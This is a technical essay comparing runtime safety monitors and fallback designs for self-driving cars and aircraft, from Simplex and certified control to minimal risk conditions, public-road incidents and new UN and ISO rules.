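Suppose the main software has missed the parked vehicle and proposes to drive straight on. The safety layer reports an obstacle 20 metres ahead, and the planner computes a path into the next lane. If that path passes the check, the car continues its trip. Neural Simplex also sends information from the safety layer to the learned software, but uses it to retrain a network, whereas the planner in Synergistic Simplex uses it immediately.

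The published procedure sets no deadline for the new plan, but the planner must finish before the car has to brake to stop in time. The lidar from the earlier example is certain to detect the parked vehicle from 21.2 metres away. At 10 m/s, this gives the planner about 1.4 seconds before the car must brake. At 15 m/s it has 0.4 seconds, and at the safe speed limit of 17.7 m/s it has none. Replanning therefore helps most when the car is travelling well below that limit.

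### The proof by cases

Let S(x) be the set of actions that satisfy the safety constraints when the car is in state x. Bansal and colleagues make three assumptions:

- The check is sound. If it accepts an action in state x, that action belongs to S(x). The check may reject safe actions, but it never accepts an unsafe one.
- There is a set of states from which the safety layer can always produce a backup action that belongs to S(x) and keeps the car's next state inside the set. The car starts in this set.
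- The safety layer is operating within its stated conditions, such as air clear enough for the lidar.

They prove that the procedure always selects an action in S(x). It can select only the original proposal, the replanned action, or the backup action. It selects either of the first two only if that action passed the check, so it belongs to S(x). The backup action belongs to S(x) by assumption.

This theorem proves less than the Simplex induction because it covers only one step at a time. The backup action keeps the next state inside the safe set, but the theorem does not require the main controller's actions to do so. Suppose the constraints forbid only a collision within the next 0.1 seconds. A car travelling at 15 m/s, 17.0 metres from the parked vehicle, could accelerate fully and still pass the check. One step later it would be about 15.5 metres away but need 15.6 metres to stop.

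Engineers can close this gap by adding a constraint that every action must leave the car able to stop. Bansal and colleagues do not specify what the constraints should be, so safety over a whole journey depends on how engineers write them.

Changing lanes also depends more on the assumption that obstacles are stationary. A car that brakes in its own lane can often rely on that assumption, but one that changes lanes may meet a vehicle coming up from behind, which the guarantee does not cover.

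### Ranking obstacles by lane

The safety layer uses lane boundaries from the main software to sort the obstacles its own lidar detector finds into three zones. It brakes for obstacles that the main software missed in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for missed obstacles in an adjacent lane, and ignores obstacles further away. In the comparison by Bansal and colleagues, Perception Simplex treats the whole field of view as the car's own lane.

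Lane detection is learned software that nobody has verified. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using the outputs of such software, because a faulty output could undermine the guarantee. They use a graph of the driving software to work out which outputs the safety layer may still use.

### The fault graph

Each node in the graph is a function, such as lane detection or planning. An arrow from one function to another means that faults can spread along it with some probability. The graph has no loops, and every path ends at the same function, here the planner. Bansal and colleagues classify each output by its position relative to the main obstacle detector, which the safety layer protects.

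| Position of the output | Example | May the safety layer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: no path leads from it to the obstacle detector or back | Lane boundaries | Yes |
| Upstream: its faults can spread to the obstacle detector | Preprocessed sensor data | No |
| Downstream: the obstacle detector's faults can spread to it | Planned path | No, pending further analysis |

The argument for using the main system's lane boundaries is that they are still correct if only the obstacle detector is faulty, so the safety layer can brake for the missed obstacle.

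If the safety layer used an upstream output, one fault could disable both it and the main detector. Suppose preprocessing software wrongly deletes some lidar points, so the main detector misses the parked vehicle. The safety layer in Perception Simplex reads the lidar data directly, so it still finds the vehicle. If it used the preprocessed data, it might miss the vehicle too. Assume the missed vehicle causes an unsafe plan with probability 0.5 and the preprocessing fault disables the safety layer with probability 0.2. The probability of failure then rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and any value above zero breaks the guarantee.

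Knowing the planned path would let the safety layer avoid the needless stop in the earlier side-street example. But the path depends on the obstacle detector's output, and feeding the path back could create a loop that the graph cannot represent. Bansal and colleagues leave this case to future work, so they have not shown that using downstream outputs is unsafe.

The safety layer reads the main controller's proposed actions, which are also downstream. This is harmless when the layer only checks those actions, because an unsafe proposal fails the check, but the layer has no such check for lane boundaries.

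### When lane and obstacle detection both fail

Suppose that lane detection and obstacle detection are both faulty. For illustration, assume that a lane fault makes the planner fail with probability f₁ = 0.3, a missed obstacle makes it fail with probability f₂ = 0.5, and a lane fault corrupts the safety layer with probability f₃ = 0.2.

Without a safety layer, either fault can cause a failure, with a combined probability of

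f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ = 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.65.

Perception Simplex handles the missed obstacle, so only the lane fault matters and the probability is f₁ = 0.30. In Synergistic Simplex, the missed obstacle can still cause a failure if the lane fault also corrupts the safety layer. The probability is

f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ = 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.03 = 0.37.

| Faulty function | No safety layer | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
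|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detection only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Bansal and colleagues prove that, when both functions fail, Synergistic Simplex is at most as safe as Perception Simplex and at least as safe as having no safety layer. They do not regard the extra risk as a weaker guarantee, because Perception Simplex guarantees safety only when obstacle detection is the only fault. They compare lane detection to brakes. A Simplex proof already assumes that the brakes work, and a car that cannot detect its lane is in danger whatever its safety layer does.

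The comparison between brakes and a learned lane detector is not entirely convincing, because engineers can test and certify brakes, while the lane detector is the kind of software that a safety layer exists to guard against. Lane errors can also be brief. Jackson and colleagues examined recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and in every lane failure they caught, the system corrected itself within a few seconds.

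Such an error may be harmless on a clear road. But if it makes a missed vehicle appear to be in the next lane, the safety layer will release the throttle when it should brake. Bansal and colleagues write that lane faults introduce no new failure modes relative to Perception Simplex, but Perception Simplex would have braked for this vehicle.

### Two outputs from one network

How much this matters depends on how often the two faults occur together. Bansal and colleagues used TransFuser++ in their main tests, a neural network that computes driving commands from camera and lidar data. They state that its lane and obstacle outputs are independent.

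The network's design makes this doubtful. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) describe a shared encoder (the network's early layers) that processes the sensor data for all the outputs. They first trained it on several perception tasks together, including vehicle detection and labelling the parts of a scene. One of the network's outputs is a top-down map with 11 classes, including lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians.

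Such sharing is common because it saves computation. The survey *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (2024) describes networks that use the same early layers to detect lanes, objects and drivable road, and one model that represents lanes and objects in a single output branch.

Whether the outputs count as independent depends on how one draws the graph. If the lane and obstacle branches are separate nodes, no arrow connects them, so the safety layer may use the lane output. But the encoder is upstream of both branches, and its faults can reach the safety layer through the lane output. The rule against upstream outputs is meant to block such paths, but it covers only direct connections. If the whole network is one node, lane detection and obstacle detection are the same function, and the classification cannot separate them.

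The theorem still holds, because it applies only when lane detection is correct, but it may cover fewer of the missed obstacles that occur in practice. Suppose lane boundaries are wrong 1% of the time. If lane errors are unrelated to missed obstacles, the guarantee covers 99% of the misses. If low sun disrupts the shared layers, so that a third of misses come with a lane error, the guarantee covers only about two-thirds.

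*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) warns that arguments from redundancy require the subsystems' failures to be statistically independent. A missing arrow in a fault graph does not establish this independence.

Separate networks would remove the shared encoder but not every common cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration faults that shift measured positions while each sensor still appears healthy. Bansal and colleagues assume that sensors do not fail. Sensors that work on different physical principles can reduce the influence of common causes on perception performance, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that they cannot eliminate it.

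### Results in simulation

Bansal and colleagues also ran the earlier CARLA test, with a missed obstacle in the car's lane, on a version of Synergistic Simplex that used only the lane information. In a second experiment, the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, close to the car's own. They ran each configuration ten times.

| Configuration | Runs with a collision, obstacle in lane | Runs with a collision, obstacle near lane | Routes completed past near-lane obstacle | Mean time for completed routes |
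|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main controller alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

With lane information, the safety layer often released the throttle where Perception Simplex would have made an emergency stop. If the runs were independent, a difference as large as 7 against 1 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But the runs repeated one simple scene, so they do not show how large the benefit would be in ordinary traffic. Three of the ten cars still failed to finish, and those that did took about 44% longer than the unprotected cars.

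The near-lane experiment measures lost capability, not safety, since even the unprotected car never hit the obstacle. The safety evidence for the version with lane information therefore comes from the ten runs with an obstacle in the lane. In all ten, Bansal and colleagues assumed that lane detection was correct. They did not test lane detection and obstacle detection failing together, because neither design guarantees safety in that case. Moving a lane boundary while hiding the obstacle would have shown how often the safety layer then fails to brake.

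TransFuser++ cannot accept outside constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested replanning in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed its route past an obstacle in its lane that the main system had missed in 29 of 39 runs (74%). It succeeded when the planner began a lane change before the car reached the zone where the safety layer would brake. Bansal and colleagues do not report a collision count for these runs or a comparison without the constraint messages. The result shows that replanning can avoid a stop, but without that comparison it is unclear how many of the 29 completed routes depended on replanning.

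Nobody has tested both directions in one system. Bansal and colleagues argue that separate tests are valid because the mechanisms are structurally independent, but the mechanisms could still interact. Suppose the main software misses a vehicle parked in the next lane, 12 metres ahead, while the car is driving at 15 m/s. The lane ranking calls only for releasing the throttle. If the planner then moves into that lane to prepare for a turn, the car will need 15 metres to stop.

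The safety layer could prevent this by checking every steering command against obstacles in all lanes, which the replanning procedure allows. The lane policy alone does not show how the car would stop in time, even though the only fault is a missed obstacle. This situation never arose in the CARLA runs because the replayed commands kept the car clear of the neighbouring obstacle.

### Checking evidence from the main controller

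Certified control, designed by Jackson and colleagues at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, also uses the main controller's better perception, but its monitor checks what it receives. With each proposed action, the main controller must supply a *certificate*, a package of sensor evidence that the action is safe.

Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary and to prevent collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions. They argue that a monitor with its own simple perception cannot do all three. In snow, for example, lidar beams reflect off the flakes, so a simple monitor sensitive enough to stop for a motorcycle may also stop for the snow. Software that reliably distinguishes the two may be too complex to verify.

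Perception Simplex relies on the kind of monitor they criticise. Its needless stops beside the near-lane obstacle fit their argument, although missing lane information, not snow, caused them.

Certified control relies on the difference between finding an answer and checking it, as in Sha's sorting example. The main controller can use any software to decide which lidar points are snow, and the monitor only has to check whether the remaining points show a clear road. A certificate contains the proposed action, the selected sensor data and, where needed, an interpretation such as the position of the lane lines. Each sensor signs its data cryptographically, so the controller can select readings but cannot invent them. If the monitor rejects a certificate, a simpler controller brings the car to a safe stop, according to MIT CSAIL's project web page, *An Interlock for Self Driving Cars*.

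### The lidar certificate

A lidar reading shows that nothing solid lies between the sensor and the point where the beam was reflected. Enough such lines, close enough together, leave no room for an obstacle above a certain size. The controller arranges its selected points in horizontal rows, and the monitor checks three properties:

- Every point is at least the car's stopping distance away.
- The rows extend across the whole lane and cover the required height.
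- The gaps between neighbouring points, and between neighbouring rows, are no larger than set limits.

The proof uses the fact that if neighbouring points are at most δ apart, and the outermost points are within δ of the lane's edges, any stretch of the lane wider than δ contains at least one point. An obstacle wider than δ and taller than the vertical gaps would therefore block one of the beams. That beam would return a distance shorter than the stopping distance, and the certificate would fail.

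Jackson and colleagues proved the fact about points by hand and checked it with an automated theorem prover for up to about 100 points. They also proved by hand that the monitor's 32 lines of code carry out the specified checks. The controller software that filters the snow and builds the certificate has 2,162 lines, including libraries.

The stated minimum height appears to contain a small error. If rows are up to u apart and each point can lie up to d above or below its row, the vertical gap can reach u + 2d, but the paper allows only u + d. Engineers can correct this by raising the minimum height or tightening the limits. The automated check missed the error because it covered only points along a single line.

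The smallest obstacle that a certificate can rule out grows with distance. In an earlier version of the paper, Jackson and colleagues give a setting that excludes obstacles at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres, or 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. At that distance, the certificate would rule out a car but not a motorcycle. An average certificate was about 3 kilobytes, and the monitor checked it in tens of milliseconds. Ruling out smaller obstacles requires more points and more time.

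They tested the design on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a 16-beam lidar. When they dropped confetti in front of the car to imitate snow, the controller filtered it out and the monitor accepted the certificate. They then hung plastic cables in front of the car to represent fallen branches and made the controller wrongly filter those out too. This left a gap in the points, and the monitor rejected the certificate. They do not report the number of trials, and the lidar software did not yet include signed data.

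Certified control handles a very dark vehicle better than Perception Simplex does, because a certificate requires positive evidence of clear space. The missing lidar points leave a gap, so the certificate fails.

The same requirement could cause needless stops on an open road. Suppose a lidar 2.2 metres above a flat road has a range of 100 metres, and the car needs 60 metres to stop. A beam that passes 1.5 metres above the road 60 metres ahead would travel another 129 metres before reaching the ground. If nothing reflects it within range, the controller has no point to fill that part of the certificate.

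### The lane certificate

Jackson and colleagues also designed a certificate for lane detection, which Synergistic Simplex accepts without a check. The main controller supplies the camera image and the curves of its proposed lane lines. The monitor first checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, about 12 feet on an American freeway. It then uses conventional image processing to find edges and bright areas in the image, and checks whether the lines match them.

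On recorded openpilot drives, including some on ordinary streets and on a rainy night, the monitor caught several lane errors. It also rejected correct lines when the paint was faded or when queuing cars hid the markings. Each check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for a production car, although Jackson and colleagues expect engineers could speed it up. They have not formally verified this monitor.

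The monitor can also accept false lane lines if it checks them against an image alone. In a video that Jackson and colleagues examined, a car using Tesla's Autopilot nearly hit a concrete barrier, apparently because its software misclassified a band of sunlight on the barrier as a lane line. Their check rejected the lines in that image, but a similar band could look like a plausible lane, so they added lidar points to the certificate to show that the lines lie on the ground. In a test with one line of tape on the floor and another on a raised platform, the monitor correctly rejected the lane.

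This combined check still relies on the main controller's estimate of the ground's position, which is unreliable on steep or uneven roads. A lane certificate could catch some of the errors that Synergistic Simplex assumes do not occur, but it could not yet prove that the lane boundaries are correct.

### What a certificate cannot show

A lidar certificate is evidence only of the size and position of obstacles. It cannot distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size, and it can miss a tall, thin pole or a horizontal parking barrier that lies between two rows of beams. It also describes a single moment, so it does not show that another vehicle will stay out of the lane. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding rules about other vehicles' behaviour to cover risks such as crossing traffic.

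Certified control also requires a main controller whose decisions can be justified with a logical argument. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with end-to-end learning, in which one network converts sensor data into driving commands. Such a network may choose a safe action without producing evidence that a simple monitor can check.

Even a controller designed to produce certificates may fail to produce one because of a software fault. The monitor will then stop the car even if the road is clear and the proposed action was safe. Jackson and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but concede that this is a problem when the intervention is itself risky.

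## Stopping as the fallback in deployed vehicles and safety rules

Most of the car designs described so far fall back on braking to a stop. In their proofs, a stationary car is safe because the models contain nothing that could run into it. On a real road, a stopped car's safety depends on where it stops and what is around it.

### Minimal risk conditions

A *minimal risk condition* is the state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot complete its trip, for example because its driving software has failed. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, gives two successive definitions. The January version describes a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised", which is a demanding goal and hard to check. The June version describes a "stable, stopped condition" that the vehicle enters to reduce the risk of a crash. This is easy to check, but a car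 can be stable and stopped in a dangerous place, such as on a railway crossing.

Braking usually works well at low speed, when the danger is straight ahead and other drivers expect cars to stop. It works less well with fast traffic behind. Suppose the safety layer brakes at 7.5 m/s² from 15 m/s, and a car with equally good brakes is following at the same speed. If the following driver takes one second to react, the cars must start at least 15 metres apart to avoid a collision. If they start 10 metres apart, the following car hits the first while travelling 7.5 m/s faster. Braking may still be the right choice if the alternative is hitting a parked vehicle, but the stopping-distance proof does not cover the car behind.

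A car stopped inside a junction blocks crossing traffic and may block an ambulance. After a collision, a car should stay where it is if someone may be underneath it, even in a busy lane. An aircraft in flight cannot stop unless it can hover.

*ADS guidance and interpretation document*, from the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, summarises proposed UN guidance under which the vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. Depending on the situation and its capabilities, it could stop in its lane, stop on the shoulder, leave the highway or drive to the nearest parking spot. Each option generally requires more perception than the one before. A car can stop in its lane with little more than working brakes and steering, but to reach the shoulder it must detect the edge of the lane and anything in the way.

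A simple safety layer therefore often cannot reach the safest places to stop. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) sets minimum requirements and test procedures for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop in lane. The emergency brake in Perception Simplex makes this kind of simple stop, and the system has to rely on the main controller to pull over.

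### Three events on public roads

The 2018 crash in Tempe, one of the four in the survey described earlier, shows the risk of delaying a fallback. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's test car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software did not identify an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before. Uber had programmed the software to wait another second before acting, because false alarms could cause unnecessary emergency braking.

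Even after the one-second wait, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it slowed the car gradually and sounded an alert for the human operator, who had not been watching the road. While its own software was driving, Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, a second detector with its own access to the brakes, although there was no proof of what it would detect. A monitor that waits longer makes fewer needless overrides, but here the wait used up most of the time left for braking.

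In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's investigation found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, after which it was programmed to leave the traffic lane. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change this behaviour.

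In this case, pulling over injured the person the car had just hit, although it is often a better fallback than stopping in traffic. The software began the manoeuvre without correct information about her position. A backup controller that steers by a faulty object list fails for the same reason. A rule to stay still after any collision depends much less on perception.

The draft UN rules on automated driving include a provision on "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent" after a collision (quoted in Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2026). The Alliance, a US industry group, objects that in many parts of the United States such an agent may take a long time to arrive. A fixed rule also has its own risks, because a car that waits in a fast lane after a minor bump could cause a second crash.

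In the third event, a power cut in December 2025 turned off traffic signals across much of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis halted at junctions. Waymo said that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. The power cut produced so many requests at once that some cars waited too long for a reply and added to the congestion.

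Stopping to ask for help is a cautious choice for a single uncertain car, but when one cause stops a whole fleet, the cars can block streets and overwhelm the people who are supposed to help. A safety argument for one vehicle does not cover this risk, and fleets are growing. Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald.

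### A takeover against one hazard

An aeroplane's fallback has to end in controlled flight. Auto GCAS, the ground-collision system described earlier, pulls the aircraft up automatically and overrides whatever the pilot is commanding. This is full replacement in the strongest sense, but it protects against only one hazard. The system does not need to diagnose why the aircraft is diving, so the same manoeuvre works whether the cause is an unconscious pilot, a distracted one or a software fault.

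In the F-16 incident of May 2016, other safeguards failed first because the student pilot was unconscious. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the instructor, flying nearby, radioed an order to recover when the student's jet was at 12,500 feet and repeated it twice. A cockpit warning sounded just above 11,000 feet, and a command to pull up followed at around 8,000. A car that alerts an inattentive operator has the same weakness, since it also relies on a person to respond.

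Ground collision is also unusually easy to guard against. Auto GCAS predicts the recovery path and compares it with a stored terrain map, so it does not have to recognise the ground with a camera. The ground does not move, and the air above the aircraft is usually empty. A car's maps do not show other vehicles, however, and the space beside it is often occupied. The success of Auto GCAS is good evidence for giving a fallback full authority, but it offers little guidance on how to detect a parked trailer.

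Auto GCAS needs only one recovery manoeuvre, but aircraft that face more hazards may need several. In a poster, Barron Associates, an engineering firm funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, proposes multiple transition and backup controllers so that an aircraft can recover from anywhere in its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly. The firm also proposes monitors at several levels, from mission planning down to attitude control. Since each level depends on the others, engineers have to prove that the separate guarantees are compatible. The poster describes this as "a highly complex RTA [runtime assurance] design".

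### Hovering above an obstacle

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts Perception Simplex to an air taxi that lands vertically. A lidar under the aircraft searches for obstacles with the same slope test used in the car. Because this test assumes that the first beam hits the ground, the safety layer also compares that beam's measured distance with the expected distance to the landing site. If the measured distance is too short, something is on or above the site.

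The safety layer can override the main controller in two ways. If the main software has missed an obstacle that the aircraft might hit, the safety layer stops the descent and makes the aircraft hover. If the aircraft is about to leave the region in which it remains controllable, a backup controller takes over from the main flight controller but continues to follow the main planner's path. The design combines a partial guarantee for perception with a Simplex takeover of low-level control. Bansal and colleagues did not implement or test the takeover, because they regard control Simplex as well established for aircraft.

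As in the car, the detection distance limits the speed. The safety layer is certain to detect an obstacle if every face is wide enough for two neighbouring beams to hit it. If the largest gap between beams is 1 degree, the layer is certain to detect an obstacle up to 28.6 metres away whose faces are all at least 1 metre wide.

How quickly the aircraft can stop its descent depends on how much thrust it has beyond what supports its weight:

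a = (F + σ)/m − g.

Here F is the maximum upward force from the engines, m is the mass, g is gravitational acceleration and σ is the combined force of wind and other disturbances, which is negative when they push the aircraft down. In the simulated aircraft, a was 4.69 m/s² under ideal conditions, with thrust capped for passenger comfort. With a 6 m/s wind, 10% extra mass and two failed engines, a fell to 1.34 m/s².

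A design with fixed assumptions has to use the lower figure on every flight. Bansal and colleagues instead estimate σ during the descent. 200 times a second, their software predicts the aircraft's vertical speed, compares it with the actual speed and attributes the difference to an unmodelled force. The safety layer keeps a short history of the resulting values of a and uses the lowest. The speed limit therefore falls as soon as conditions worsen, but rises only after the low values have dropped out of the history.

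In a simulated wind of 3 m/s, the estimated deceleration averaged 4.25 m/s². With negligible computing delay, that would raise the speed limit for the 1-metre obstacle from 8.8 to 15.6 m/s. In a simulated landing from 100 metres, the method reduced the landing time by 34.2%. The saving was smaller than the higher speed limit might suggest because the aircraft started from rest and had to slow down near the ground.

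Bansal and colleagues also placed an obstacle 50 metres above the ground. When it was directly below the aircraft or 2 metres to one side, the aircraft stopped and hovered above it. When it was 3 metres to one side, outside the landing path, the aircraft landed normally. No run ended in a collision. The simulation contained no main perception software, so the safety layer treated every obstacle it found as one the main software had missed. The tests show that the aircraft can stop in time, but not how often the safety layer would interrupt a landing that the main software was handling safely.

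Tracking the aircraft's capability also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the aircraft is descending at 15.6 m/s when its available deceleration suddenly drops from 4.25 to 1.34 m/s², increasing its stopping distance from 28.6 to 91 metres. The safety layer lowers the speed limit immediately, but the aircraft takes about five seconds to slow to the new limit. If the lidar detected an obstacle 28.6 metres below at the moment of the drop, the aircraft would hit it at about 12.9 m/s.

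Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this period of danger but argue that a collision would require several unlikely conditions at once, and that the lidar often detects obstacles before the guaranteed distance. They add that a fixed worst case is hard to establish because engines lose thrust with age and can fail in many ways. These are good reasons to expect few collisions, but the faster landing still depends on an exception to the guarantee. Engineers could remove the exception for any chosen loss of deceleration by setting the speed limit as if that loss had already happened.

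A hover is only a temporary minimal risk condition, because it uses energy continuously. If the obstacle moves or the main software detects it, the landing resumes. If the fault persists and the obstacle stays in the landing path, a person has to intervene, perhaps remotely, so the fallback depends on somebody being available, as it did in the San Francisco power cut.

### What developers say they use

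The following descriptions of commercial systems are company claims, because public accounts come mainly from the companies that build them. Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, described its approach in *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020). It was developing two complete driving systems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and testing them in separate fleets, instead of combining data from all sensors into one model of the surroundings, as many developers do. In the finished car, the camera system would be the "backbone" and the other a backup.

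Both systems pass their models through Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's framework of safe-driving rules. Mobileye claims that it can validate each system with tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions, because the car would fail only if both systems failed at once. This holds only to the extent that their faults are independent, and a mistake in the shared rules would affect both.

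Mobileye's second system resembles the separate detector in Perception Simplex, but it is meant to handle the whole driving task, so it should be able to do more than stop. It is also much harder to verify than a short geometric program, and Mobileye supports its safety claims with redundancy and testing instead of a proved detectability model.

In January 2026, NVIDIA said that its software for a new Mercedes-Benz model runs a learned driver alongside a conventional driving system, and that a safety evaluator switches to the conventional system when confidence in the learned driver is low. This arrangement has the parts of a Simplex design, but a Simplex guarantee would also require a proven recoverable region and an accurate state estimate.

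### What standards require of a fallback

ISO 26262, one of two international standards that divide the problem for cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, such as a computer crash that stops the brake commands. Engineers rate each hazard and apply stricter development methods to the more serious ones. They may divide a strict requirement between redundant components only if those components are sufficiently independent.

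ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its intended function is inadequate for the situation. One example is a neural network that misses a sideways trailer even though nothing in the computer has broken. Engineers have to look for conditions that trigger such failures and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither standard requires a Simplex design, but a verified monitor could support the safety case under both.

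The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes how to use runtime assurance to keep an aircraft with complex functions within safe bounds. It covers the monitor that checks the complex function and the recovery functions that take over from it, so engineers must provide assurance for the fallback as well as for the decision to use it.

In June 2026, the United Nations vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must run audited safety management systems, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and monitor the vehicles after release. Vehicles must also record safety-relevant data, which should help investigators reconstruct what a fallback did.

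According to the forum's session reports, collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules depend more on these management duties and on the manufacturer's safety case than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer can therefore choose its own architecture but has to justify it. A proposed amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would have manufacturers describe how a driving feature responds to failures, whether by fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems or the removal of driving functions. A partial guarantee against missed obstacles could be part of the safety case, but the manufacturer would need other evidence for lane errors, planning mistakes and anything else the guarantee doesn't cover.

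The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the rules but criticised how the draft defined safe driving. The draft required performance at least equal to that of a "competent and careful human driver", which the group said nobody can yet measure. The draft also required that driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions", which the group called unachievable because sensors can be blocked and cars need distance to stop. A partial guarantee deals with the same limits by applying only up to a maximum speed and above a minimum obstacle height. These conditions make it narrower than the UN requirement but much easier to test.

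The legal effect of the rules differs between countries. The forum adopted identical rules under two treaties, according to The Korea Herald. Under one, a car produced in a member country can be sold in other member countries without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under the other, which has no mutual recognition. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), each country in that second treaty is expected to start its own process to adopt all or part of the rules, or to explain in writing why it cannot. Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM reported roughly one month after the vote, but the secretary of the responsible UN working party told AFP he expected January 2027.

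The rules also require manufacturers to report some cases in which a vehicle fails to reach a minimal risk condition, which the UN drafts call a mitigated risk condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering association SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the draft would not require manufacturers to report a vehicle that reached this condition but stopped in an unsafe place, and that it did not define an unsafe place. A car that stopped in the middle of a junction could therefore count as a successful fallback. Manufacturers also would not have to report conflicts with other road users during the manoeuvre.

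## Choosing between a partial guarantee and full replacement

Every safety layer prevents some crashes and sometimes intervenes when no crash was coming. To choose a design, engineers have to compare the crashes each design prevents with the lost speed, interrupted journeys and crashes it causes.

### Four designs compared

| | Simplex | Safety filter | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
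| Faults covered | Any fault in the main controller's software | Any fault in the main controller's software | Missed obstacles, including large overestimates of distance | Missed obstacles, while lane detection is correct |
| Control taken | All of it, until a release condition | The smallest correction that keeps the vehicle safe | Emergency braking until the main software lists the obstacle | A request for a new plan, then throttle release or braking |
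| Main assumptions | State estimate wrong only within known bounds; accurate vehicle model; verified backup controller | State estimate wrong only within known bounds; accurate vehicle model; a safe command available in every cycle | Clear air; stationary obstacles above a minimum height; working brakes | Those of Perception Simplex, plus lane detection that does not fail together with obstacle detection |
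| Permanent cost | Main controller confined to the recoverable region | Mild limits that begin further from danger | Speed cap set by the detector's range | Speed cap set by the detector's range |
| Cost per intervention | Loss of the main controller's abilities, often a full stop | Usually a small deviation | A full stop if the fault persists | Often only a delay |

Simplex covers the most kinds of fault in the main controller, but it doesn't protect against missed obstacles if its monitor uses the main software's object list. Where most crashes begin with a missed obstacle, Simplex may prevent fewer crashes than Perception Simplex.

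The speed cap slows the car whenever the main controller could safely have driven faster. Bansal and colleagues plot one run from their test with an obstacle near the lane, in which the unprotected car finished first because it exceeded the safe speed limit.

Simplex and safety filters need the same kind of state estimate, so the choice between them depends on the vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues warn that abrupt switching can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant. Filters avoid this but need more computing power. Older aircraft may have little to spare, so a simple fixed response, such as a climb at a set rate, can suit them better. People also trust familiar manoeuvres more readily. Pilots accepted Auto GCAS partly because it rolls the wings level and pulls up, as they were trained to do.

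### When full replacement fits

Full replacement requires a trustworthy state estimate. A pendulum with an angle sensor has one, and so does an aircraft with a position sensor and a terrain map. A car in traffic has one only if its perception software detects every relevant obstacle, which can't be assumed when perception may be faulty.

It also needs a backup controller that engineers have verified for every situation in which it might take over. Verification is easiest if the vehicle can reach a state in which it can stay safe indefinitely. For a car, this usually means standing still. Hobbs and colleagues give other examples, such as an aircraft circling in clear air. In their model, a spacecraft that has to keep its distance from another one without running out of fuel can coast around it on an ellipse for as long as necessary with its engines off.

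The third condition is that the vehicle can interrupt its mission without serious consequences. A delivery robot that stops in a warehouse aisle loses a few minutes, but a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. Some situations rule out a takeover. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery during a landing or mid-air refuelling, and the pilot must be able to interrupt any recovery it starts.

All three conditions can hold for a slow vehicle on a closed site, where engineers know what obstacles to expect and no other vehicle is following at high speed. They rarely all hold on public roads.

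### When a partial guarantee fits

A partial guarantee makes sense when one fault class causes a large share of crashes and engineers have a verifiable detector for it. For self-driving cars, the evidence that missed obstacles are such a class comes mainly from the four investigated crashes described earlier, so developers should check it against their own records. The guarantee is most useful when nobody can build a verified controller for the whole task, because the safety layer needs only a simple response, such as braking.

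Choosing a partial guarantee makes sense only if one class of fault dominates and the verified detector covers that class. If wrong lane boundaries caused most of a developer's crashes, a verified obstacle detector would address the wrong problem. The developer would do better to improve lane detection or work on a check for it, such as the lane certificate in certified control.

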